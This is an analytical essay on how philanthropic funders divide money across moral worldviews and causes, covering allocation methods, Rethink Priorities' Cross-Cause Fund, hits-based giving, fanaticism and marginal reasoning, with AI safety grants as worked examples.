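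In 2016 Karnofsky relied heavily on diminishing returns, guessing that ten times as much money in a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews and one looks five times as good as each of the others. If one unit is what a tenth of the budget achieves under one of the other nine worldviews, an equal split achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting everything into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5 = 10. The table extends the example, and its last two columns show the split that achieves the most.

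| How good the best worldview looks | Everything on it | Equal split | Best possible split | Its share of that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the others | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 20 times | 40 | 29 | 43 | 89% |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 202 | 99% |

Diminishing returns therefore justify real diversification only when the worldviews are within about a factor of 10 of one another. Hen campaigns and nets may or may not be that close. A donor who sees a 1% chance that hens count as much as people, and a 99% chance that they don't count at all, would have rated the campaigns 100 times as good as nets on the 2016 figures. In a discussion of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a member of its staff estimated the current number at about 10 hens per dollar instead of 200. With the other assumptions unchanged, the campaigns would be only five times as good as nets. Better data on campaign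 costs could move this donor from the bottom row of the table to the top one without any change in moral views.

Coefficient Giving now finds a different argument most compelling, which is that worldviews may be *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing good under one with good under another. If so, nobody can say that one worldview's opportunities are 100 times better than another's, and the funder divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It calls incommensurability a controversial position in philosophy and accepts that dividing money this way will fail to maximise impact by any single standard.

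The incommensurability argument fits some of the four worldviews better than others. People who disagree about whether hens matter may have no neutral way to settle the question. But global health and scientific progress both aim largely at longer, healthier and richer lives, and differ mostly in how they pursue them. More evidence could show that one does much more good per dollar, so incommensurability gives no reason to keep funding both.

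Karnofsky also used a thought experiment about fairness, in which people with different values must agree on how to use money before learning which of them will have it. They might agree that whoever ends up rich should fund everyone's favourite cause up to the point of steeply diminishing returns. If a cause achieves half as much with a tenth of the money, the rich person loses about half of what they could have done for their own cause, and everyone else gains a great deal. This argument holds even if values can be compared, but it offers a reason to respect other people's values, which a donor who only wants to do the most good may not accept.

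The remaining reasons are practical. A funder with staff in several causes can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best, and lessons from one field sometimes help in another. Varied work also attracts more varied staff. A funder can judge its record more easily from ten long shots than from one, and if it bets everything on AI safety, it may never learn whether its judgment was good. These reasons hold even if values can be compared. They don't justify giving causes large shares of the budget, though, since a funder can keep a competent team in a cause for a small fraction of the cost of funding it fully.

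These arguments apply only weakly to small donors. Karnofsky did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, who can't exhaust the best opportunities in any cause, and Coefficient Giving still says that such donors can reasonably stay within one area.

### Methods for dividing the money

A funder that has decided to diversify needs a rule for dividing its money. Suppose it has $100 million to spend on health or AI safety, and gives 60% credence to a worldview focused on people alive today and 40% to one focused on the long-run future. The numbers show how much good $1 million does according to each worldview.

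| | Health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Present-focused worldview (60%) | 10 | 2 |
| Future-focused worldview (40%) | 1 | 1,000 |

The simplest rule is to divide the budget among worldviews in proportion to the funder's credence in each, and to spend each share according to that worldview's priorities. Under this rule, health gets $60 million and AI safety gets $40 million.

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option. For each option, the funder multiplies the value under each worldview by their credence in that worldview, then adds the results. Health scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 per $1 million and AI safety scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401.2, so AI safety gets all the funding. If returns don't diminish, it would still get all the funding even if the funder had only 1% credence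 in the future-focused worldview.

That result depends on both rows using the same units, which are hard to choose. Suppose a hen is equally likely to count for as much as a person or for a thousandth as much. If a person is worth exactly 1, a hen is worth 0.5 on average. If instead a hen is worth exactly 1, a person is worth about 500 on average, which makes a hen worth 0.002 of a person. The same beliefs give answers that differ 250-fold, depending on which value the donor holds fixed.

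A *moral parliament* gives each worldview delegates in proportion to its credence and lets them decide together. With 100 delegates and a simple majority vote, the 60 present-focused delegates would send the whole budget to health. Supporters usually imagine the delegates negotiating instead, so that a minority can win on the questions it cares about most by giving way on others.

*Nash bargaining*, named after the mathematician John Nash, turns the negotiation into a formula. It chooses the split that maximises

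(gain to worldview 1)^(credence in 1) × (gain to worldview 2)^(credence in 2)

where each gain is measured from what happens if the talks fail. If nothing at all gets funded in that case, the formula gives about $50 million to each cause. AI safety receives more than 40% because the present-focused worldview sees some good in it too. If failure instead means that each worldview spends its own share, the split stays at $60 million and $40 million, because any change would make one of them worse off.

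| Method | Health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shares by credence | $60m | $40m |
| Expected choiceworthiness | $0 | $100m |
| Majority vote in a parliament | $100m | $0 |
| Nash bargaining, nothing funded if talks fail | $50m | $50m |

Multiplying all of the future-focused worldview's values by a million would not change the bargained split. Bargaining therefore needs no common scale, and high stakes alone can't give one worldview the whole budget. The drawback is that the split also stays the same when one worldview's stakes really are larger. None of these rules is neutral, and a funder with settled credences could still defend any of the four splits.

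### The exchange-rate objection

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has criticized worldview diversification for a further problem with fixed shares. A funder that could move a dollar from one cause to another but doesn't is implicitly setting an exchange rate between them. If the shares stay the same while opportunities change, the implied rate changes too.

Suppose a funder gives $50 million a year each to health and animal welfare. In the first year, the last dollars spent on health save a life for every $5,000, and the last dollars spent on animal welfare spare 10 hens per dollar, so the funder is treating one life as worth 50,000 hens. In the second year, the easiest animal welfare campaigns are over, and a dollar spares only two hens. By keeping the same split, the funder now treats a life as worth 10,000 hens, even though there is no new evidence about what hens feel.

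Both worldviews would do better by trading:

| | Lives saved | Hens spared |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: move $1 million from health to hens | −200 | +10 million |
| Year 2: move $2 million from hens to health | +400 | −4 million |
| Total | +200 | +6 million |

A defender of fixed shares might reply that if lives and hens are incommensurable, the funder has no true exchange rate to get wrong. That answers the complaint about inconsistency, but fixed shares are still wasteful because the trade saves more people and spares more hens. It is better by each worldview's own standards, so the funder can favor it without comparing lives with hens.

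A better reply is that the trade requires foresight. If nobody could have known in the first year that campaigns were about to become less effective, the funder can't be blamed for missing the trade. But the people running the campaigns can often see that the easy targets are running out. Fixed shares also let grantees plan ahead and spare staff an annual fight over the budget, which may be worth some lost trades.

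The most natural remedy is to treat the shares as starting budgets that worldviews can lend to one another. This keeps diversification and gives up only the fixed annual split. Berger's rule of equalising the value of the last dollar across funds goes further, because it requires an exchange rate between them. If worldviews are incommensurable, the rule can apply only to funds that share a worldview.

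### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them by an explicit algorithm. The organization's 2023 cross-cause model compared projects but left users to decide how to act on the comparison. The new model also produces a recommended split among eight existing funds: two in global health, including GiveWell's, three in animal welfare, and one each for AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks.

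For each fund, the researchers first estimated how much good an additional dollar would do and how quickly that amount falls as the fund grows. At launch, the estimates covered every combination of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight attitudes to risk. Risk-neutral estimates use the plain expected value, while others discount very optimistic outcomes or give extra weight to possible harm. Each fund had 48 numbers, in units suited to its work, such as years of life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided.

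The model then scored each fund under 14 worldviews. A worldview picks one of the eight attitudes to risk and says how much each kind of benefit and each time period counts. In simplified form:

score = moral weight × (1 − AI discount) × sum over periods of (impact in period × weight on period)

The AI discount accounts for the chance that an AI catastrophe would cut short the benefits of other work, so it does not apply to the AI fund.

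In the last stage, the model divided an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it received money. It did this separately with nine aggregation methods, including Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness, and averaged the results, weighted by the researchers' credence in each method. A companion tool, the Donor Compass, runs donors' answers to four main questions through the same model.

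Rethink Priorities has since changed several parts of the model. According to its *Methodology*, by November the model used six aggregation methods, and each worldview had separate discounts for effects that fade and for effects whose direction nobody can predict. The model also separated the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. Someone with a cautious worldview may dislike gambling on a 50% chance that a chicken feels pain, but there is no such gamble if the chicken certainly suffers half as much as a person. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities prefers bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

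### What drives the split

One reader of the launch post, *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, quoted a share of 46% for animal welfare. Another objected that animal welfare got 2.5 times as much as human welfare and that AI risk got about a third. If both were describing the same split, global health received about 18% and the three catastrophic-risk funds about 36% combined, so the "third" for AI probably includes money for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. In November, Rethink Priorities still described animal welfare's share as relatively large, and attributed it to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks.

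The share of funding for catastrophic risks is very sensitive to the weight on effects more than 500 years away. As an invented example, suppose $1,000 given to a health fund saves 10 years of life soon, while $1,000 given to an AI fund saves two years of life within the next 500 years and a million years of life after that. With no weight on effects after 500 years, the health fund is five times as good. With a weight of 1%, the AI fund is about 1,000 times as good. The two are equal at a weight of 0.0008%, and probably no one has an opinion that precise.

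Rethink Priorities confirms that any weight meaningfully above zero can have this effect. It relies on the mix of worldviews to limit the effect. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Even a worldview that gives weight to the distant future may avoid some catastrophic-risk funds if it is very cautious, because a project that backfired could do permanent harm.

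The far-future estimates also assume that the present is a time of perils. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the risk might instead stay level or rise and fall repeatedly, and hopes to model these possibilities later. This is a large omission because the assumption accounts for most of the value in the last period.

The AI discount affects the budget much less than one would expect. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities set it at 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or cause prioritization. Raising it to 90% makes AI work look six times as good relative to everything else, but the AI fund grows only slightly. Funding for catastrophic risks as a whole falls, because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. A worldview that rejects long shots still rejects them after the discount, and bargaining preserves that worldview's influence over the budget.

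### Criticisms of the inputs and the team

The hen estimate shows how much judgment goes into a single input. Rethink Priorities averaged two sources for the cage-free campaigns of The Humane League, an animal charity. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that the campaigns helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar. The Humane League's own report gave two hens per dollar, which Rethink Priorities multiplied by 6 to 15 to account for bringing reforms forward. It then cut the result by 70%, which it called "a rough guess", because new money probably achieves less than past money did. This gave 3.6 to 9 hens per dollar.

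Vasco Grilo, who had asked about the figures, pointed out that the researchers had not applied the same cut to the other source, even though it also described past spending. Grilo also argued that the Donor Compass leaves out a reasonable range of views about animals. Its lowest setting above zero counts a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a person's, but a donor who weighted animals by neuron count would choose about a millionth. Rethink Priorities replied that such donors can use the tool's advanced mode. Another user found that mode unusable without specialist knowledge and could not work out what the question about AI risk meant.

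Nick Laing made a more general criticism about the people choosing the inputs. He asked the AI model Claude to review the team's backgrounds, and reported that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare while none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that critics should point to specific inputs they think are wrong. But Laing's method was crude rather than unreasonable, since Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from two of its research groups, and Laing had looked up one of them. Publishing the assumptions makes errors easier to find, but with so many judgment calls, a slight bias in each could shift the result without any one of them being clearly wrong.

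Financial ties are another possible source of bias. Six of the eight recommended funds belong to organisations that have given grants to Rethink Priorities, and a seventh belongs to GiveWell, which has commissioned research from it. Rethink Priorities discloses these ties and says it analyses every fund independently. Such ties would be difficult to avoid in a field this small.

Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first distribution was just over $700,000. That is less than one of the model's $2 million steps, so diminishing returns can hardly explain why the money was split among so many funds. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of a much larger donor's portfolio, which makes sense if other donors follow the same plan or leave the same gaps. If they do neither, the case for splitting such a small sum depends on moral compromise.

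### How much goes to AI and other catastrophic risks

Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews, but its spending roughly shows the result. In 2025 it committed $351 million to AI safety, at most 35% of the more than $1 billion it directed that year. For 2026 it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and has set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. AI safety would receive about half if it funded nothing else, but its spending on animals, science and other causes must lower that share. Counting biosecurity would raise the total for catastrophic risks in both years.

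AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons together received about 36% of the Cross-Cause Fund at launch, according to the readers' figures. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides that money among the three than in the rest of its allocation, because the division depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each.

A funder can change these shares without changing how credible it finds each worldview. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, explains that Coefficient Giving's surge in global health giving is meant partly to build organisations that can handle billions of dollars from new donors. Global health's share of the budget may therefore rise in 2026 and fall again afterwards.

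## Hits-based giving and bets on small probabilities

Whichever worldview it favours, a funder must decide how many failures to accept. *Hits-based giving* means funding many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few very large successes. It makes sense when payoffs are very unequal. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each. Ninety achieve nothing, nine avert 250 deaths each, and one averts 100,000. The portfolio averts about 1,020 deaths per $1 million, roughly four times what malaria nets achieve. The funder could make another 300 useless grants of the same size and still beat nets, but without the one big success, the original portfolio would avert only about 23 deaths per $1 million, about a tenth of what nets achieve.

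Karnofsky set out the case for hits-based giving in 2016, writing that Open Philanthropy would consider work "more than 90% likely to fail". In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths is exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who reasons this way doesn't value risk for its own sake. Karnofsky still expected long shots to be the better choice often, partly because philanthropists, unlike companies and governments, don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public.

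The other main reason was the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for early research on crop yields in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. If the foundation deserves even 1% of the credit, it saved 10 million lives. Saving that many with malaria nets would cost about $41 billion. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on long-term efforts to change the American legal profession, with no way of predicting success.

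These examples had large effects, but as Karnofsky noted, large effects need not be good ones. The examples also leave out failures. Karnofsky replied that most of the donors involved would have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists, so there can't be thousands of forgotten failures behind each success. His argument limits the number of failures but doesn't give a success rate. A later EA Forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, proposed a study to measure that rate.

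### How often a portfolio has no hit

At an Open Philanthropy event in 2017, Karnofsky described a donor who makes ten big bets, of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" and one succeeds. If each bet has a 10% chance, one success is the average result, but there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. For *n* independent grants that each have a chance *p* of success:

chance of no hit = (1 − *p*)^*n*

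If a funder makes 100 grants, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 95% sure of at least one hit, the funder would need to make about 300 grants.

The odds are worse if the grants depend on a shared assumption, for example, that safety methods developed on today's AI will work on much more capable systems. In the table, each of the 100 grants still has a 1% chance of success overall, so the expected number of hits is always one.

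| How the 100 grants are related | Chance of no hit |
|---|---|
| Independent | 37% |
| All need an assumption that is 50% likely to be true | 57% |
| All need an assumption that is 10% likely to be true | 90% |
| All succeed or fail together | 99% |

If every hit adds the same amount of good, a funder who maximises expected value can ignore these differences. If one solution to a problem is enough, though, the second and third add little, and the portfolio is worth far less when its grants are correlated. A funder in this position should back competing approaches, including some whose premises its staff doubt. But Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that it is difficult even to tell how correlated two lines of research are.

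### Giving without proof or consensus

Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for hits should give up several ordinary safeguards. It shouldn't demand strong evidence, since good evidence usually exists only where others have already spent heavily. It shouldn't defer to experts, though it would be a bad sign if no expert agreed with it. It should accept controversy and fund some projects that it can't fully justify in writing. It should also tolerate some conflicts of interest, because the people whose advice it values most may be friends of its staff.

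Instead of these safeguards, Karnofsky wanted staff to know a field deeply, consider the best and worst plausible outcomes, and give strong leaders money with few conditions. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought a compromise among many was unlikely to be extraordinary.

Each exemption is reasonable, but together they remove most of the ways an outsider could spot a bad grantmaker. Someone who funds friends' unproven ideas against expert advice may be far-sighted or just wrong, and results will show which only slowly. Suppose a good grantmaker has a hit with one grant in ten and a poor one with one in fifty. Twenty failures in a row are then 5.5 times as likely from the poor one, which is useful evidence. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.2%, even a hundred failures in a row are only about twice as likely from the poor one.

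### What science funding shows

Science agencies have made enough grants that researchers can study some of these choices. In 1980, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised the biologist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to target specific genes in mammalian cells. He devoted almost all of the grant-funded work to it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity*, then ask whether more tolerant funding produces more breakthroughs. They compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes. Howard Hughes funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time, and its first review is lenient. After adjusting for earlier differences between the groups, they estimated that Howard Hughes support led to 39% more papers, and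 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. One would expect increases in both hits and flops if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

The comparison was not a randomised trial, though. According to a critique on the blog Nintil, the 73 Howard Hughes scientists already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the 393 in the comparison group before their appointments. By the end of their careers the ratio was about 2.7. Statistical adjustment can remove only differences that researchers can measure, and the institute's interviewers were looking for promise that a publication list doesn't show. Its scientists also got generous funding, so even a real effect might come from the money instead of the freedom.

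New Zealand's Health Research Council chose among shortlisted applicants by lot, which allowed a randomised comparison. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years and found no clear effect of winning on publications or citations. The plausible range for publications ran from a third fewer to 39% more, so the study was too small to settle much about average output. A group of 88 people followed for about four years could also easily include no breakthroughs.

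There is better evidence that ordinary peer review penalises risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of NIH grants. Depending on how they measured risk, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. Among renewed grants, the risky ones produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that the penalty was too harsh.

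Panel meetings may be part of the cause. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation in which individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. After the panels met, novel proposals were 7–9% less likely to get funding than conventional ones with the same scores. This supports Karnofsky's distrust of committees.

Hits-based giving doesn't imply that one enthusiast should decide what to fund. Some funders are trying "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Wang compared ways of choosing enough of them to increase the number of accepted papers by a tenth. Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations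 than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually keen, which did about as well as papers chosen at random.

Wang's measure suits a funder who wants good average results better than one looking for hits, because it uses percentiles, which give almost the same score to a paper that transforms a field and one that just enters the top 1%. A specialist who has followed a field for years may also know more than a conference reviewer. Still, the two studies together favour averaging separately collected opinions over relying on a committee meeting or a lone enthusiast.

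Several funders now use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and winners are drawn at random from the rest. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the Volkswagen Foundation among them. The British Academy began using one in 2022, mainly to save assessors' time and reduce unconscious bias. Where reviewers can't tell good proposals apart, a lottery doesn't lower the quality of what gets funded. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of successful applications would sometimes have failed with different reviewers. But a lottery selects hits only as often as they occur among the finalists, so it helps a hits-based funder only if the grantmakers have no real skill at choosing.

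### Four AI grants

Coefficient Giving now works much as Karnofsky recommended. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In 2026 the funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Its best-known early success is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the student project that became MATS. The programme now admits only 4–7% of applicants, and according to Coefficient Giving its alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. But people who can get into such a selective programme might well have found safety jobs without it, so the share of alumni working in the field overstates what the training achieved. Later and larger grants also paid for most of the growth.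 Even so, the 2019 grant was small enough that it would have been a good use of money if it had brought forward the careers of a few dozen capable researchers.

The OpenAI grant is harder to classify. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the company's board to help oversee its safety and governance work. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this was more than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI was mainly getting a prominent safety funder's public approval.

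Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI could have done harm if OpenAI sped up a dangerous technology. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum thread, includes the defence that OpenAI would certainly have started anyway and didn't depend on the grant. Karnofsky used his board seat to press the other leaders to spend time on safety, but it is hard to tell what any one board member changed.

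The defence is plausible and weakens the case for harm. It also means that the grant's value depends almost entirely on the board seat. Nearly ten years later, people who know the case well still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm. The simple model of hits-based giving assumes that a failed grant loses only the money, so it doesn't cover a grant like this one, which could also do great harm. For such grants, the worst plausible case matters as much as the best.

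The third case began in August 2023, when Manifund, which lets selected individuals make grants with other donors' money, gave $143,000 to start a research organisation called Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculated that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all such grants.

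The $160 million for Resolution is a concentrated bet, slightly larger than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spread over more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. If each of those grants had a 1% chance of being a hit, they would produce about two hits on average. To be the better use of the money, Resolution would have to do at least as much good, on average, as two such hits.

### Later funding as proof of success

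Manifund's calculation treats a charity like a start-up. When investors value a company at 53 times the original price, an early shareholder can sell and keep the gain, but Manifund owns no shares in Timaeus. The $160 million is a cost that someone else has paid in the hope of future results, which Resolution has barely begun to produce.

A large follow-on grant is still some evidence that the early work was good, because specialists looked at it and wanted more. But the evidence is weaker when funders share assumptions and friends, as they do in AI safety. Follow-on funding also depends on how much money is available. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024, so an average project from 2023 would probably have raised more by now even if its work had achieved little. And if every early donor counts the later grant as a return, their claims may add up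 to more than the grant.

Some of Manifund's smaller grants offer better evidence. In July 2023 it gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom. Both went on to build tools for studying what happens inside AI models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use Neuronpedia's. When researchers adopt a tool, that shows it helps with their work. This is closer to the goal of reducing catastrophic risk than raising money is, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Manifund also chose these examples from a longer list after seeing how they turned out. To show that its grantmakers have skill, it would need to count the failures too, using a definition of success fixed in advance.

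### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Hits-based giving relies on expected value, which leads to strange conclusions when probabilities are tiny. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger claims magical powers and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow for your wallet today. Even if you almost certainly don't believe this, the stranger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet, as long as your doubt stays fixed. One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief, just as rough estimates of enormous benefits deserve more shrinkage. This works only if the probability you assign to the promise falls at least as fast as the reward grows.

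*Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good you could have for certain. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) discusses a calculation by Bostrom that shows how this view could govern philanthropy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 lives. Bostrom concluded that cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (The multiplication gives a figure ten billion times larger.) On this reasoning, almost any project with a story about how it reduces extinction risk is better than saving people from malaria.

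The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the obvious response, ignoring very small probabilities, has awkward consequences. Their argument starts with a certain benefit and repeatedly trades it for one that is 1% less likely but ten times as large. Each trade seems a clear improvement, yet the chance of getting the benefit falls to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 trades and about 1 in 540 million after 2,000. Anyone who prefers the original benefit must either reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism on similar grounds, arguing that the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects fanaticism may, for example, have to let a choice depend on remote events that the choice can't affect.

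Tarsney proposes a rule that requires taking ordinary gambles but not fanatical ones. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Neither a certain gain of 1 nor a 50% chance of gaining 3 dominates the other, since only the first guarantees at least 1 and only the second can reach 3. But someone who cares about the total value in the world is also unsure how much value there is already. If that uncertainty is large enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every possible total, so it dominates.

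If the background total follows a two-sided exponential curve, for example, the gamble dominates once the average deviation is a little over 2. With a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, the average deviation would have to be about a billion times the certain gain, however large the prize. Below that, the rule permits the long shot without requiring it. This seems sensible, but it doesn't give a fixed cut-off, and people who think the universe may contain vast amounts of value are very uncertain about the background total.

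### What risk aversion does to the case for AI safety

A donor can also reject pure expected value because it is risk-neutral. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion, which have different implications for work to prevent extinction.

| What the donor especially wants to avoid | Effect on extinction-risk work |
|---|---|
| The worst states of the world | More attractive, though bets on an astronomically good future become less so |
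| Making no difference, or making things worse | Less attractive |
| Relying on probabilities that are mostly guesses | Usually less attractive |

Risk-averse donors can therefore disagree about AI safety even if they accept the same estimates. Rethink Priorities (2023) tested this with hypothetical projects costing $100 million each, counting only people alive in the next few generations. In expected value, two of the projects were about ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. Each had a 90% chance of changing the risk. If the first project changed the risk, it was 90% likely to reduce it rather than increase it. The second was only 55% likely to do so, but its reduction would be larger.

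A slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm made the second project worse than doing nothing. The first project stayed better than doing nothing but mostly lost its clear advantage over nets. It kept that advantage, at least under mild aversion, when the donor cared about changing the probability of a catastrophe rather than preventing one. For a cautious donor, confidence that a project won't backfire can matter more than the size of its possible benefit.

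A donor may understandably want to avoid funding work that makes no difference, but that wish is about the donor's own role. Someone who cares only about what happens to other people has no reason to mind whose grant turns out to be decisive.

### Is AI risk a small-probability bet?

By the figures people now discuss, reducing AI risk isn't a small-probability bet for the world as a whole. Wiblin's 2017 range for a serious catastrophe was 1–10%, and Dalrymple's much-reduced estimate of extinction risk is still 5–8%. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. If a $10 billion effort removed a tenth of a 5% risk, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is well within the range of probabilities that ordinary public policy deals with.

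A single donor's chance is much smaller. The first of Rethink Priorities' two projects lowers the risk by 0.016 percentage points per $1 billion. The table applies that rate to gifts of different sizes.

| Gift | Chance that it prevents the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 6,250 |
| $100 million | 1 in 62,500 |
| $1 million | 1 in 6 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 625 million |

By comparison, $10,000 spent on nets has about a 90% chance of averting at least one death, so nets are the better choice for a donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped somebody.

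The small probabilities in the table come from dividing up a larger effort, so they don't make the donation a Pascal's mugging. A thousand donors who each give $1 million together have a 1 in 6,250 chance. If each ignored any probability below one in a million, none would give, and whether the effort was funded would depend on how many people split the cost. Donors can avoid this by asking whether the whole effort has a reasonable chance of working. The mugger's offer fails that test, because the promise would be no more believable if a thousand people handed over their wallets.

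AI safety passes this test only if the work does reduce the risk, and the rate of reduction in the table is an assumption. At that rate, the work saves lives more cheaply than bed nets even if only people now alive count, but if the true rate is a hundredth of that, bed nets are much better. A donor could still prefer AI safety in that case by counting trillions of possible future people, but this relies on the kind of reasoning that critics of fanaticism reject.

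## Marginal reasoning, portfolios and coordination among donors

A funder can also use Berger's rule of equalising the value of the last dollar to divide a fixed budget between causes. Suppose another $1 million does 30/*R* units of good in AI safety and 10/*R* in pandemic prevention, where *R* is the field's total funding in millions of dollars. If the two fields have $40 million between them, the best split is $30 million for AI safety and $10 million for pandemic prevention, because another million then does one unit of good in either field.

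The rule applies to all donors' money combined. If other people have already given AI safety $20 million and pandemic prevention nothing, a donor with the remaining $20 million should give $10 million to each. If the donor instead copied the ideal proportions, giving $15 million to AI safety and $5 million to pandemic prevention, the next dollar would do more than twice as much good in pandemic prevention as in AI safety. A donor's own portfolio can therefore look quite different from the one they want the world to have.

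### When many people take the same advice

Suppose AI safety has $30 million and pandemic prevention has $5 million. Another million does one unit of good in AI safety and two in pandemic prevention, so an adviser recommends pandemic prevention. If a thousand readers with $20,000 each follow the advice, pandemic prevention ends up with $25 million, and the next million does only 0.4 units of good there. The readers would have done best to give $11.25 million to AI safety and $8.75 million to pandemic prevention, even though no single reader had a reason to choose AI safety.

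*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) repeats Hendrycks's earlier warning that such rankings can't guide a whole research community, and extends it to influential intellectuals and grantmakers.

They are right about rankings, but a grantmaker can still reason at the margin by recalculating after each step, as the Cross-Cause Fund's model does. An adviser has a harder job because nobody knows how many readers will follow the advice. The adviser can reduce this problem by publishing a funding target for each field and announcing when donors have reached it.

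### Projects that need a founder first

Comparing the next dollar across projects works only for projects that can already take money. In March 2026, Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving had historically worked in a "marginalist" mode but now needed to pay more attention to solving whole problems. Nearly every fund had a larger budget, and many of the best grants had gone to organisations that didn't exist until staff recruited a founder or more or less built them. Those grants were far above the funding bar once the organisations existed.

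A made-up example shows why starting a new organisation can be a good use of a grantmaker's time. Suppose a grantmaker has 500 hours, enough to review 25 existing proposals of $500,000 each. If each dollar granted does 10% more good than the funder's bar requires, the extra good is worth $1.25 million spent at the bar. Starting a new organisation also takes 500 hours and works one time in four, but if it succeeds, it can use $10 million at three times the bar. The extra good is then worth $5 million on average, although the grantmaker moves only a fifth as much money. The funder can reach the right answer here through marginal reasoning if it treats staff hours as the scarce resource.

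Berger's models for this kind of work are his colleagues Lewis Bollard, who has led the farm animal programme since 2015, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity around a four-part plan of protective equipment, safer buildings, detection and rapid medical countermeasures. Berger also expected some AI teams to spend 2026 starting organisations that could grow in the next two years. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in the meantime, but by August it was on track to nearly triple.

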